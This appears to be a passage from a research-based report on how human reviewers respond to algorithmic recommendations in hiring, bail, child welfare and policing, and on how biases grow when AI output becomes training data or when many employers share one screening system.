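The professionals may have held their views on nationality more firmly than their views on gender. They had rated gender as the least important of the six characteristics, while 60 percent said they preferred German applicants. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. People with such a preference have no particular reason to drop it when a tool leaves nationality out.

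Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair tool to suit their own preferences and followed the discriminatory one more often when it agreed with them. Their main test gives only limited support for such selective reliance, because the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair tool, the discriminatory tool and no tool at all. People seem to have brought their preferences with them, and the tools seem to have neither strengthened nor weakened those preferences. The result also eases a worry that people could use a fair score as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely.

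### When reviewers copy the machine

People followed advice much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an American experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. The researchers analysed 1,526 screening scenarios completed by 528 people recruited online. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which the participant chose that person. In every remaining scenario, the participant had therefore chosen two candidates from one group and one from the other.

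The researchers checked that the four good CVs were about equally strong. All the candidates were men, and the CVs indicated race through names and membership of student and heritage associations. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set how strongly its recommendations favoured one group. They based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models had ranked CVs. The table shows how likely participants were to choose two white candidates rather than one.

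| Share of AI recommendations for white candidates | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 41% |
| Half | 49% | 54% |
| About three-quarters | 75% | 70% |
| All | 90% | 85% |
| About a quarter | 25% | 23% |
| None | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no statistically clear preference for either group when they had no AI or when its recommendations were balanced. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. They followed it noticeably less closely only when the bias was most extreme, and even then the difference was small. Which group the AI favored made little difference, so participants were not simply using it as an excuse to act on a common prejudice.

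Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor still followed them. For high-paid jobs, they were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended none of them than when there was no AI. Among people who said the recommendations weren't important to them, an extreme bias that fitted racial stereotypes changed choices by an average of 4 points, while an equally extreme bias against the stereotypes changed them by 49 points. These participants may have noticed only the first bias because it was a familiar kind.

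These results probably overstate how closely a recruiter would follow a real tool. No real jobs depended on the choices, and participants earned $8.65 whatever they chose. Because the candidates were equally good, following the AI didn't lower the quality of the candidates chosen, and a hurried person could reasonably use its advice to break a tie. In the European Commission study, the applicants differed, the professionals had stated their own preferences, and a bad choice could cost them money. Those differences may explain much of the gap between 55 percent and 90 percent.

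But ties are common in real hiring, where several applicants are often good enough. A reviewer who sees two recommended candidates of the same race also can't tell from that one vacancy whether the tool is biased. The pattern appears only over many vacancies, and a manager who hires twice a year may never see enough of them.

### Recruiters who could search for themselves

The best evidence for human review in hiring comes from Kaya and Bogers' study of 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the Danish job portal. For each vacancy, the recruiter could look at the model's list of 100 candidates and then search the CV database, or skip the list and search from the start.

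Their measure, the conditional demographic parity ratio, divides the women's selection rate by the men's. It was 0.699 for the model's top recommendations.

| Candidates whom recruiters... | Recruiters who skipped the list | Recruiters who consulted it |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed in search results | 0.687 | 0.734 |
| Clicked on | 0.693 | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.854 |

Recruiters who consulted the list contacted the most gender-balanced set of candidates, though women were still under-represented. Kaya and Bogers give the advantage over unaided recruiters as 0.063, but the averages in the table differ by 0.041. The larger figure matches the difference between the candidates contacted by unaided recruiters and those whom recruiters found in their own searches after consulting the list. The ratio for the latter group was 0.876.

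Recruiters chose when to consult the list, partly based on a vacancy's difficulty and industry, so the two columns cover different jobs. The ratio for the model's own recommendations was 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters consulted the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 for the rest. The consulted vacancies therefore had an advantage of about 0.03 in the model's recommendations alone. That could explain most of the 0.041 gap, so the study is weak evidence that recruiters do better with the model than without it.

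The evidence that recruiters corrected the model is stronger, because it comes from the same vacancies. Where recruiters consulted the list, the model's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and the candidates recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791. Recruiters could not see names, photos or gender while searching, so they probably did not correct the model just by picking out women. Vacancies with more balanced lists had a very slightly higher share of candidates who responded positively, so the correction doesn't seem to have made the choices worse.

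### Kentucky's judges and the advice not to set bail

In US courts, a judge often decides whether a defendant must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants' risk since 1976. From March 2011 the formula added up points for twelve facts, such as 7 for a new charge while another case was pending and 2 for having no settled local address. Judges learned whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but not the score. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate, yet judges released only 32 percent of those defendants without money bail.

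In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The formula for scoring risk did not change, so Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of advice from the effect of a prediction. Decisions not to set money bail became about 50 percent more common in low- and moderate-risk cases. There was no similar rise in high-risk cases, for which the law gave no recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright's 2025 revision attributes to the advice alone a rise of 30 to 40 percent among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

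Albright argues that the advice protected judges from blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. After the law passed, a judge who released a defendant could point to the legislature's recommendation. Among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent, even though judges already knew that these defendants were low-risk. A reviewer may therefore follow advice without believing that the machine knows better, and training people to be more sceptical of machines would not change that.

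Judges still often rejected the advice. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the advice. The actual increase was 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent. This is smaller than the change Albright measured, probably in part because some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

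The law also widened a racial gap. Albright found that Black defendants benefited less from the advice than white defendants with identical scores. Most of the difference arose because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow the advice.

A gap can appear this way even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge follows the advice in 60 percent of cases and sees 900 white and 100 Black defendants, while another follows it in 40 percent of cases and sees 500 of each. Across both courts, 53 percent of white defendants avoid money bail, compared with 43 percent of Black defendants.

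The Intercept (2020) reports a more direct effect, a 2019 finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score to set cash bail for Black defendants. It quotes the researcher Megan Stevenson as saying that judges took "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. Unequal treatment by individual judges and differences between courts may both occur, but they call for different remedies, because telling judges to treat similar defendants alike would do little about differences between courts. Albright's 2025 revision leaves out the comparison by race, so the finding about differences between judges rests on the earlier version.

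Albright's evidence on Kentucky's disparities points more towards how judges responded to the advice than towards the risk tools. The scoring didn't change in June 2011, so it can't by itself explain a gap that widened then among people with the same score. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, published by the Kentucky Law Journal, instead attributes the disparities to the tools and suggests that the state may need to rebuild its algorithm.

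### Most judges' overrides made predictions worse

A judge who overrides a tool may have important information that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges there had to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, defined as missed court dates and new arrests.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply by releasing more people. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, the researchers asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

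Judges had jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges dealt with similar defendants. The researchers used the more lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released more people.

On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges chose their overrides no better than at random. The pattern was similar for missed court dates alone, which matters because arrests depend partly on where the police look.

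The skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides. The defendants in those cases also looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges had similar politics and years of experience, though far fewer of the skilled judges had worked in law enforcement.

Skilled and less skilled judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the less skilled judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race when deciding on money bail, while the skilled judges put more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other,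 low-risk defendants.

### Overrides that helped in Allegheny County

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than most of these judges. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a tool calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using public records about the family. A call screener considers the score and the caller's account, then decides whether the county should investigate.

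For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to check whether the screeners noticed bad advice. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Automation bias would have led them to follow wrong scores as readily as right ones.

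*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied four years of screening and estimated that the tool alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 percent. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool could not take into account.

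The comparison is partly hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide every case. The effect on accuracy was also less clear than the effect on the gap, and a smaller gap is not an improvement if it means screeners missed children in danger. But the two studies together are good evidence that experienced staff can catch some errors and reduce a disparity.

### Information, time, authority and feedback

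Reviewers did best when they had independent information. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account, and Jobindex's recruiters could search the whole database, but Wilson and colleagues' participants had only four equally good CVs and the AI's opinion of them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI worked together. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

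Access to information is not enough, because the information has to be relevant and the reviewer has to use it well. A manager at a bail charity told The Intercept that its homeless clients do return to court when they get help, which Kentucky's formula couldn't take into account. Knowing this could help a judge make a better decision than the formula, but a judge who merely distrusted people without an address would make a worse one. The hospital doctors also had extra information, in their patients' records, yet they barely corrected the care-management scores.

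More *time* allows a reviewer to look past the recommendation. At Jobindex, women's representation rose as recruiters gave candidates more attention. It was higher among the candidates they clicked on than among those they viewed, and highest among those they contacted. Research that Recchia and colleagues cite found that automation bias gets worse when people have more to think about at once. But extra time doesn't always help. In one of Recchia and colleagues' own experiments, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

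Reviewers also need the authority to disagree without being punished for it. Jobindex's recruiters could ignore the model's list, but professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and that they needed clearer guidance on when to override a tool. At some benefit agencies, staff review has been little more than a formality.

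Public pressure can distort how a reviewer uses that authority. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal afterwards, and defendant misconduct had changed little. Holding reviewers accountable for one kind of visible mistake can therefore make them follow a tool's advice more often without making their decisions more accurate.

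Finally, reviewers need feedback to learn when to trust a tool and when to trust themselves. Jobindex's recruiters could see how many of the candidates they contacted responded positively. For recruiters who consulted the list, gender balance improved over the 27 months, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that these recruiters were learning the model's strengths and weaknesses. The professionals in the European Commission study complained that they never found out whether their decisions or the tool's had been right.

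A single dramatic case gives a judge poor feedback, as the less skilled judges' reactions to a violent arrest show. A court would do better to give each judge a regular record of the tool's recommendations, the judge's decisions and the later outcomes, broken down by group. In the two-group example, this record would show a judge that equal numbers of overrides were releasing more people from group A and jailing more from group B. It still couldn't show how the jailed people would have behaved if released.

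## How small biases grow when AI output returns as data

A court's records of bail decisions may become training data for its next risk tool. Recruiters' choices from a model's list of candidates can also become training data, as can the labels raters approve after seeing an AI's suggestion. A bias in one system can pass to the next through this data, and it can grow, partly during training itself.

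### How a 53/47 lean becomes 100/0

Suppose raters label pictures at random, choosing "sad" 53 percent of the time and "happy" 47 percent, so the pictures don't help a model predict the labels. If the model also answers at random in those proportions, it will match about 50 percent of the labels (0.53² + 0.47²). If it always answers "sad", it will match 53 percent. Training rewards matches, so the model learns to answer "sad" every time. RLHF can also turn a modest majority into a near-unanimous one, for a different reason.

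*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53 percent of the time, and most of the excess came from their first few answers.

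The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers and showed it 300 new groups of faces, half of them sad. It classified 65 percent as sad. To find out why, they retrained it on other sets of labels. In the table, the lean is the number of percentage points by which "sad" answers exceed 50 percent.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Lean in the labels | Accuracy of the model | Lean in the model's answers |
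|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| True answers with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The same small bias stayed small when the labels were otherwise accurate, but completely determined the model's answers when the labels were otherwise random. A simplified example shows how the participants' 53 percent "sad" labels could become 65 percent in a model's output. Of every 100 groups, 70 are easy, and people correctly label 35 of them sad and 35 happy. The other 30 are too close to call, and people guess "sad" for 18 of them, for a total of 53. A model that can't tell the hard ones apart either will match the most labels by calling all 30 sad, for a total of 65.

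Having a model report probabilities is one way to limit the growth. In the pure-noise case, it would give every picture a 53 percent chance of being sad, and the bias would grow only if someone labeled every picture above 50 percent "sad".

### People who learn from the model

Glickman and Sharot next tested how the model affected people. Fifty new participants first judged groups of faces without the model and answered "sad" 49.9 percent of the time. They then judged 300 more groups. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in 33 percent of the cases where the model's was different.

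The change in their first answers is more important, because they gave these before seeing the model's answers and so couldn't have copied them. The share of first answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7 percent in the first block of trials to 61.4 percent in the last, and averaged 56.3 percent.

A chain made up only of people did not amplify the bias. Another 50 participants studied the original group's answers and then judged new faces. They answered "sad" 54.8 percent of the time, which was not clearly different from the original group's 53 percent. When 50 more people worked with this second group's answers, the share of "sad" answers barely changed, from 50.6 to 51.5 percent.

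In the two chains, the model's answers were more biased than the people's, and participants also knew which they were seeing. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers ran two more groups and told them the wrong source for the answers.

| Whose answers participants saw | Whose they thought they were | Switched when the other disagreed | "Sad" answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
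| The model's | An AI's | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| The model's | A person's | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People's | An AI's | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People's | A person's | 11% | No clear change |

Both the stronger bias and the AI label contributed. People were almost three times as likely to defer to the same human answers when they thought an AI had produced them.

Nobody trained a second model on the new participants' answers, so the experiment tested each step of the loop but did not complete it. Still, those participants ended up more biased than the people whose labels had trained the model, and that increase is necessary for bias to grow with each pass through the loop.

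In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points on average raised participants' estimates by only about 2 points, or 5 in a longer follow-up. A model that was trained on those estimates and merely reproduced them would have been less biased than the original algorithm. An accurate algorithm cut participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were about the same size. People may therefore be poor judges of whether a biased tool has affected them.

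Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgment. They asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for pictures of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up about 44 percent of financial managers. Fifty participants looked at these pictures, and 50 others looked at abstract patterns. Before and after viewing the images, everyone chose which of six people, each of a different race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. Among those who saw the Stable Diffusion pictures, choices of white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. Among those who saw the patterns, they fell slightly, from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. A follow-up with a slightly different task gave similar results.

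No one knows how long these effects last. People who judged the faces on their own soon lost their initial bias, so some of the bias that others learned from the model might also fade once they stopped using it. But someone who uses a biased tool every working day would keep renewing the effect.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The researchers could measure this because they knew the true answers. An organisation that makes decisions about people often learns the outcome only for those it accepts. A bank, for example, finds out whether its borrowers repay, but never whether a rejected applicant would have. Researchers call such incomplete records *selective labels*, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail decisions as its example.

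A lender doesn't see whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so it can correct mistakes in applicants' favour but not mistakes that lead it to reject them. Suppose a hypothetical bank has made 20 loans in each of two towns, where one borrower in ten would default in the long run. By chance, four borrowers default in the first town and none in the second. If the bank refuses to lend where the default rate is above 15 percent, it stops lending in the first town. It continues in the second, and its estimate there soon rises towards the true 10 percent. Its estimate for the first town stays at 20 percent, because there are no new loans to correct it.

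Groups with few past loans are more exposed to this. With 20 loans and a true default rate of 10 percent, bad luck alone will produce an observed rate of 20 percent or more about one time in eight, but with 200 loans it almost never will.

Retraining often doesn't solve the problem. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) shows mathematically that a lender who approves only applicants above its current cut-off can end up with a cut-off that is too high, and so accept too few people from minority groups. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained only on accepted people can end up arbitrarily far from the one the lender would get if it saw everyone's outcome. This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often lenders come close to it.

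A lender could instead predict the missing outcomes. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show that simple ways of handling missing outcomes don't guarantee fairness over time. Their method predicts the outcomes and estimates how much those predictions distort the measure of fairness. In tests on partly artificial data, it did about as well as a system that knew every outcome.

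### Two districts with the same crime

Police patrols can add to crime records as well as leave gaps in them. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. A program sends every patrol to the district with more records, where they record ten incidents a day. After ten days, the first district has 160 recorded incidents and the second still has 40, so the first district's share has risen from 60 to 80 percent. The patrols would have found just as many incidents in the second district if the program had sent them there.

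*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a milder rule than sending all patrols to one place. The rule divides patrols between districts in proportion to their recorded incidents. If the first district has 60 percent of the recorded incidents, it gets 60 percent of the patrols, which find 60 percent of the new incidents. On average, the skew in the records doesn't grow, but nothing corrects it.

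In any single city, chance also moves the split. Ensign and colleagues showed that the first district's share eventually settles at a random value, and that the starting counts alone determine how likely each value is. From 60 and 40 records, the share will settle between about 50 and 69 percent in 95 of 100 cases. From 6 and 4 records, the range is about 30 to 86 percent, because a few chance finds early on shift the share much more. If the police chose a district by tossing a fair coin each day, they would learn that the two districts had equal crime.

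Even when crime rates differ only slightly between districts, the proportional rule eventually sends every patrol to the same district. Ensign and colleagues give an example in which a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other. From an even start, the second district gains records 1.1 times as fast, which brings it more patrols. It then gains records even faster relative to the first, and its share of patrols keeps rising past the 52 percent that its crime would justify.

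With such a small difference, however, the process is very slow. If each district began with 50 records, the second would need more than a trillion recorded incidents before it received 90 percent of the patrols. The loop runs much faster when the districts differ more in crime, or when the software discards the older, more balanced records.

Ensign and colleagues included both in a simulation based on drug records and estimated drug use in Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the one with more should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. When the program learned only from what patrols found, it moved towards sending all the patrols to that area. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also found that simulated patrols in Baltimore were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day.

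Reports from residents weaken the loop considerably, because people can report crimes where there are no patrols. If these reports count as much as the crimes that patrols find, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends about 60 percent of patrols to the top Oakland area, only 3 percentage points too many. This assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues say is unlikely.

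### Testing the policing loop in real cities

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a field experiment in Los Angeles that did not find the racial bias critics expected. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol. Each day's map came from either an algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers weren't told which. The experiment found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the areas the algorithm picked, but more crime happened there too. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

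This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did, but much weaker evidence against a feedback loop. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car crime, not from arrests, and Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for arrest data. Days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analysts' maps also alternated in the same divisions, so a slow distortion of the crime records would have affected both. Brantingham and Mohler had also worked on an earlier study of the same experiment. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, several of that study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, which sold the software.

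*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found that whether patrols raise or lower recorded crime, and so the direction of the feedback loop, depends on the type of crime. In November 2019, a large US jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used to choose patrol areas. The software kept calculating which areas it would have chosen before the change, so Jabri could compare places that officers were told to patrol with similar places that they weren't told to patrol. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 areas. Weaker evidence suggested that they increased recorded traffic incidents, which officers often discover themselves.

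A program that learns from burglaries could therefore correct itself, since patrols would lower the numbers that drew them, while one that learns from traffic stops could reinforce itself. Jabri also found that patrols widened racial gaps in arrests. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, and arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise. So even a program without a runaway loop can have unequal effects.

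Some developers have avoided the data most likely to create a feedback loop. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) reports that one early tool used calls for service but not arrests, and that researchers in Philadelphia used only crimes reported by victims. Neither the Los Angeles study nor Jabri's examined a program that learned from drug arrests, where the theory predicts the strongest loop.

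### Labels that an AI suggests

AI output also returns as data when a company has a model suggest labels and pays people to check them. This costs less than labelling from scratch, and the approved labels can train the next model. If a reviewer overlooks a mistake, the next model learns it as a correct answer.

If a model makes 1,000 suggestions and 100 are wrong, reviewers who fix half of the mistakes and change nothing else will produce labels that are 95 percent correct, up from the model's 90 percent. But the 50 remaining errors all came from the model. A developer who tests the old model against these labels will therefore measure its accuracy as 95 percent, which is 5 points too high.

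Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check such suggestions. They had 2,784 raters look at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and raters had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and knew which were wrong.

Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Some raters had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the raters could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

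Raters who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. They therefore let more errors through, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for raters' characteristics. The extra work thus changed which mistakes people made without clearly making the labels worse. Neither the bonus nor the early errors made a meaningful difference.

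The raters' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI a week earlier. The more sceptical raters caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. A company that recruits AI enthusiasts as reviewers may therefore get worse labels, even for a factual task like this one.

The type of error mattered most. Raters caught 82 percent of mistyped figures, but only 31 percent of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. If five such raters checked each label independently and the majority decided, they would miss about 4 percent of the typing errors, down from 18 percent for a single rater, but 82 percent of the rule errors, up from 69 percent. The wrong labels that remained would then look especially reliable, because most raters had agreed on them.

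Not all of this can be blamed on deference to AI. In one table the suggestion was correct, but raters needed specialist knowledge to see that, and only 21 percent accepted it. The tables may have been too hard. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they couldn't measure how much the suggestions changed the labels. They also didn't train a model on the results, so the study shows which errors are likely to enter the next model's training data, but not whether they would grow there.

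### Breaking the loop

A lender can learn about the people it would normally reject by accepting a few of them at random. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* proposes limiting how far below the cut-off the lender goes and how often. With a cut-off score of 600, for example, the lender might approve one in twenty applicants who score between 560 and 600. Some will default, and the lender has to accept those losses to find out whether the cut-off is right.

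Employers can do something similar when they choose whom to interview. For *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), Li, Raymond and Bergman built a CV-screening algorithm that gives extra credit to the applicants the firm knows least about, which MIT Sloan calls an "exploration bonus". Using recruitment data from a Fortune 500 company, they found that it improved the quality and diversity of the people selected. A standard algorithm, trained only to pick people like those who had done well before, selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

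Random checks are harder to justify where a mistake can injure someone. A court can't release dangerous defendants just to improve its data. But it can sometimes learn from existing differences, such as those between lenient and strict judges, which Angelova and colleagues used.

Police can also correct their records for how often they patrol each district. Ensign and colleagues suggest discarding more of the incidents from heavily patrolled districts. If 90 percent of patrols go to one of two districts with equal crime, they might record 90 incidents there and 10 in the other. Keeping 10 percent of the first district's incidents and 90 percent of the second's leaves 9 from each. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct split. But the correction can't help a district that no patrol visits, because there are no records to keep.

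An outside measurement doesn't have this problem. The Oakland simulation took its estimates of drug use from a health survey, which includes people whether or not the police patrol their street. A police department could compare its records with a survey of crime victims. Surveys have errors too, but a program's past patrol decisions don't cause them.

For labels, the equivalent is to have people label a random sample without seeing the AI's suggestions. If these labels differ systematically from the ones reviewers approved, the suggestions are probably influencing the reviewers. Fresh labels can still contain people's own biases, as in the faces experiment, where people showed a bias before any AI was involved. When there is a correct answer, developers should take the most care over hard cases, because a model is most likely to turn a slight bias into a rule in those cases.

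## Many employers using the same screening system

A bias can reach many employers at once when they buy the same screening software or build on similar models. This situation is called algorithmic monoculture, a term from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Under algorithmic monoculture, applicants risk being turned down by every employer they apply to, which is called *systemic rejection* or, in some papers, "systemic exclusion".

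### How separate decisions come to agree

Suppose 20 firms each independently interview a random 25 percent of the same applicants. Each firm passes over 75 percent of them, any two firms both pass over about 56 percent (0.75 × 0.75), and all 20 pass over about 0.3 percent (0.75^20). If the firms instead share one ranking, they hold the same number of interviews, but all with the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75 percent get no interview at any firm.

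Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. Applicants differ in ability, so careful recruiters will often reject the same weak candidate even if they never speak to one another. But employers can also agree because they share a mistake. They may use the same model, different models that learned from the same documents, or the same faulty information, such as a test the applicant took on a bad day.

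In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much different language models vary in which applicants they favor. They had 20 models from five companies score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms all filling the same kind of job. Each firm picked one of the models at random and interviewed the 25 percent of applicants it scored highest. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview at all. Five or six firms choosing fully independently would have left out about the same share.

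Kim and colleagues point out that some of those applicants may have suited the job badly. To find out whether the models also shared mistakes, the researchers rated 450 pairs of CVs and jobs by hand and measured how far each model's score was from the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. That probably overstates how strongly the models' errors are correlated, because both models were compared with the same human ratings. If the human misjudged a CV, both models will seem to have made the same error.

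Multiple-choice questions don't have this weakness, because their answers are known. On one collection of 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would produce a match 33 percent of the time. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even when the models came from different companies. An employer that switches vendors may therefore get much the same errors, and this may become more common as models improve.

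### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained records from pymetrics, a company that sells screening software. The records cover 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

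Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. To build a model for a position, pymetrics used game results from at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role as positive training examples, and random profiles from its database as negative examples. The model learned to tell the two sets apart, then scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

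The models therefore scored applicants on how closely they resembled people the employer already had. The training examples could not show that someone who played the games quite differently would have done the job just as well. If past recruiters had favoured one group, that group would be over-represented among the positive examples, and any style of play more common in the group could raise an applicant's score. The models used game results rather than race, and pymetrics tried to remove gaps between groups from each model. The employer influenced its model mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples.

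On average, pymetrics recommended 58 percent of a position's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, though they had no record of what employers did next. They argue that recruiters could not have read every application, since a position drew about 2,400 on average.

### How an average can hide a gap

When all positions are pooled, the models recommended 58.3 percent of applications from white people, 56.8 percent from Hispanic people, 53.3 percent from Asian people and 52.5 percent from Black people. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled the company's data in the same way and found nothing that would prompt an investigation.

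Pooling results across employers can hide a large gap at one of them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply to each of two firms. One firm's model recommends 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones, so the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 0.67. The other firm's model recommends 60 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white ones. Together, the models recommend 100 Black and 110 white applicants, for a ratio of 0.91. The second firm's results don't help a Black applicant whom the first firm turned down unless that person also applies to the second.

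Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, wherever enough applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions, or 10.6 percent. They used a stricter statistical standard than usual for this count because, across hundreds of tests, some gaps will look convincing by chance. The usual standard would give 136 positions.

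| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if selection rates there had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

A tenth of positions received a quarter of Black people's applications because some of these positions were very popular. By the same test, only 4 of 877 positions had an adverse impact on white applicants.

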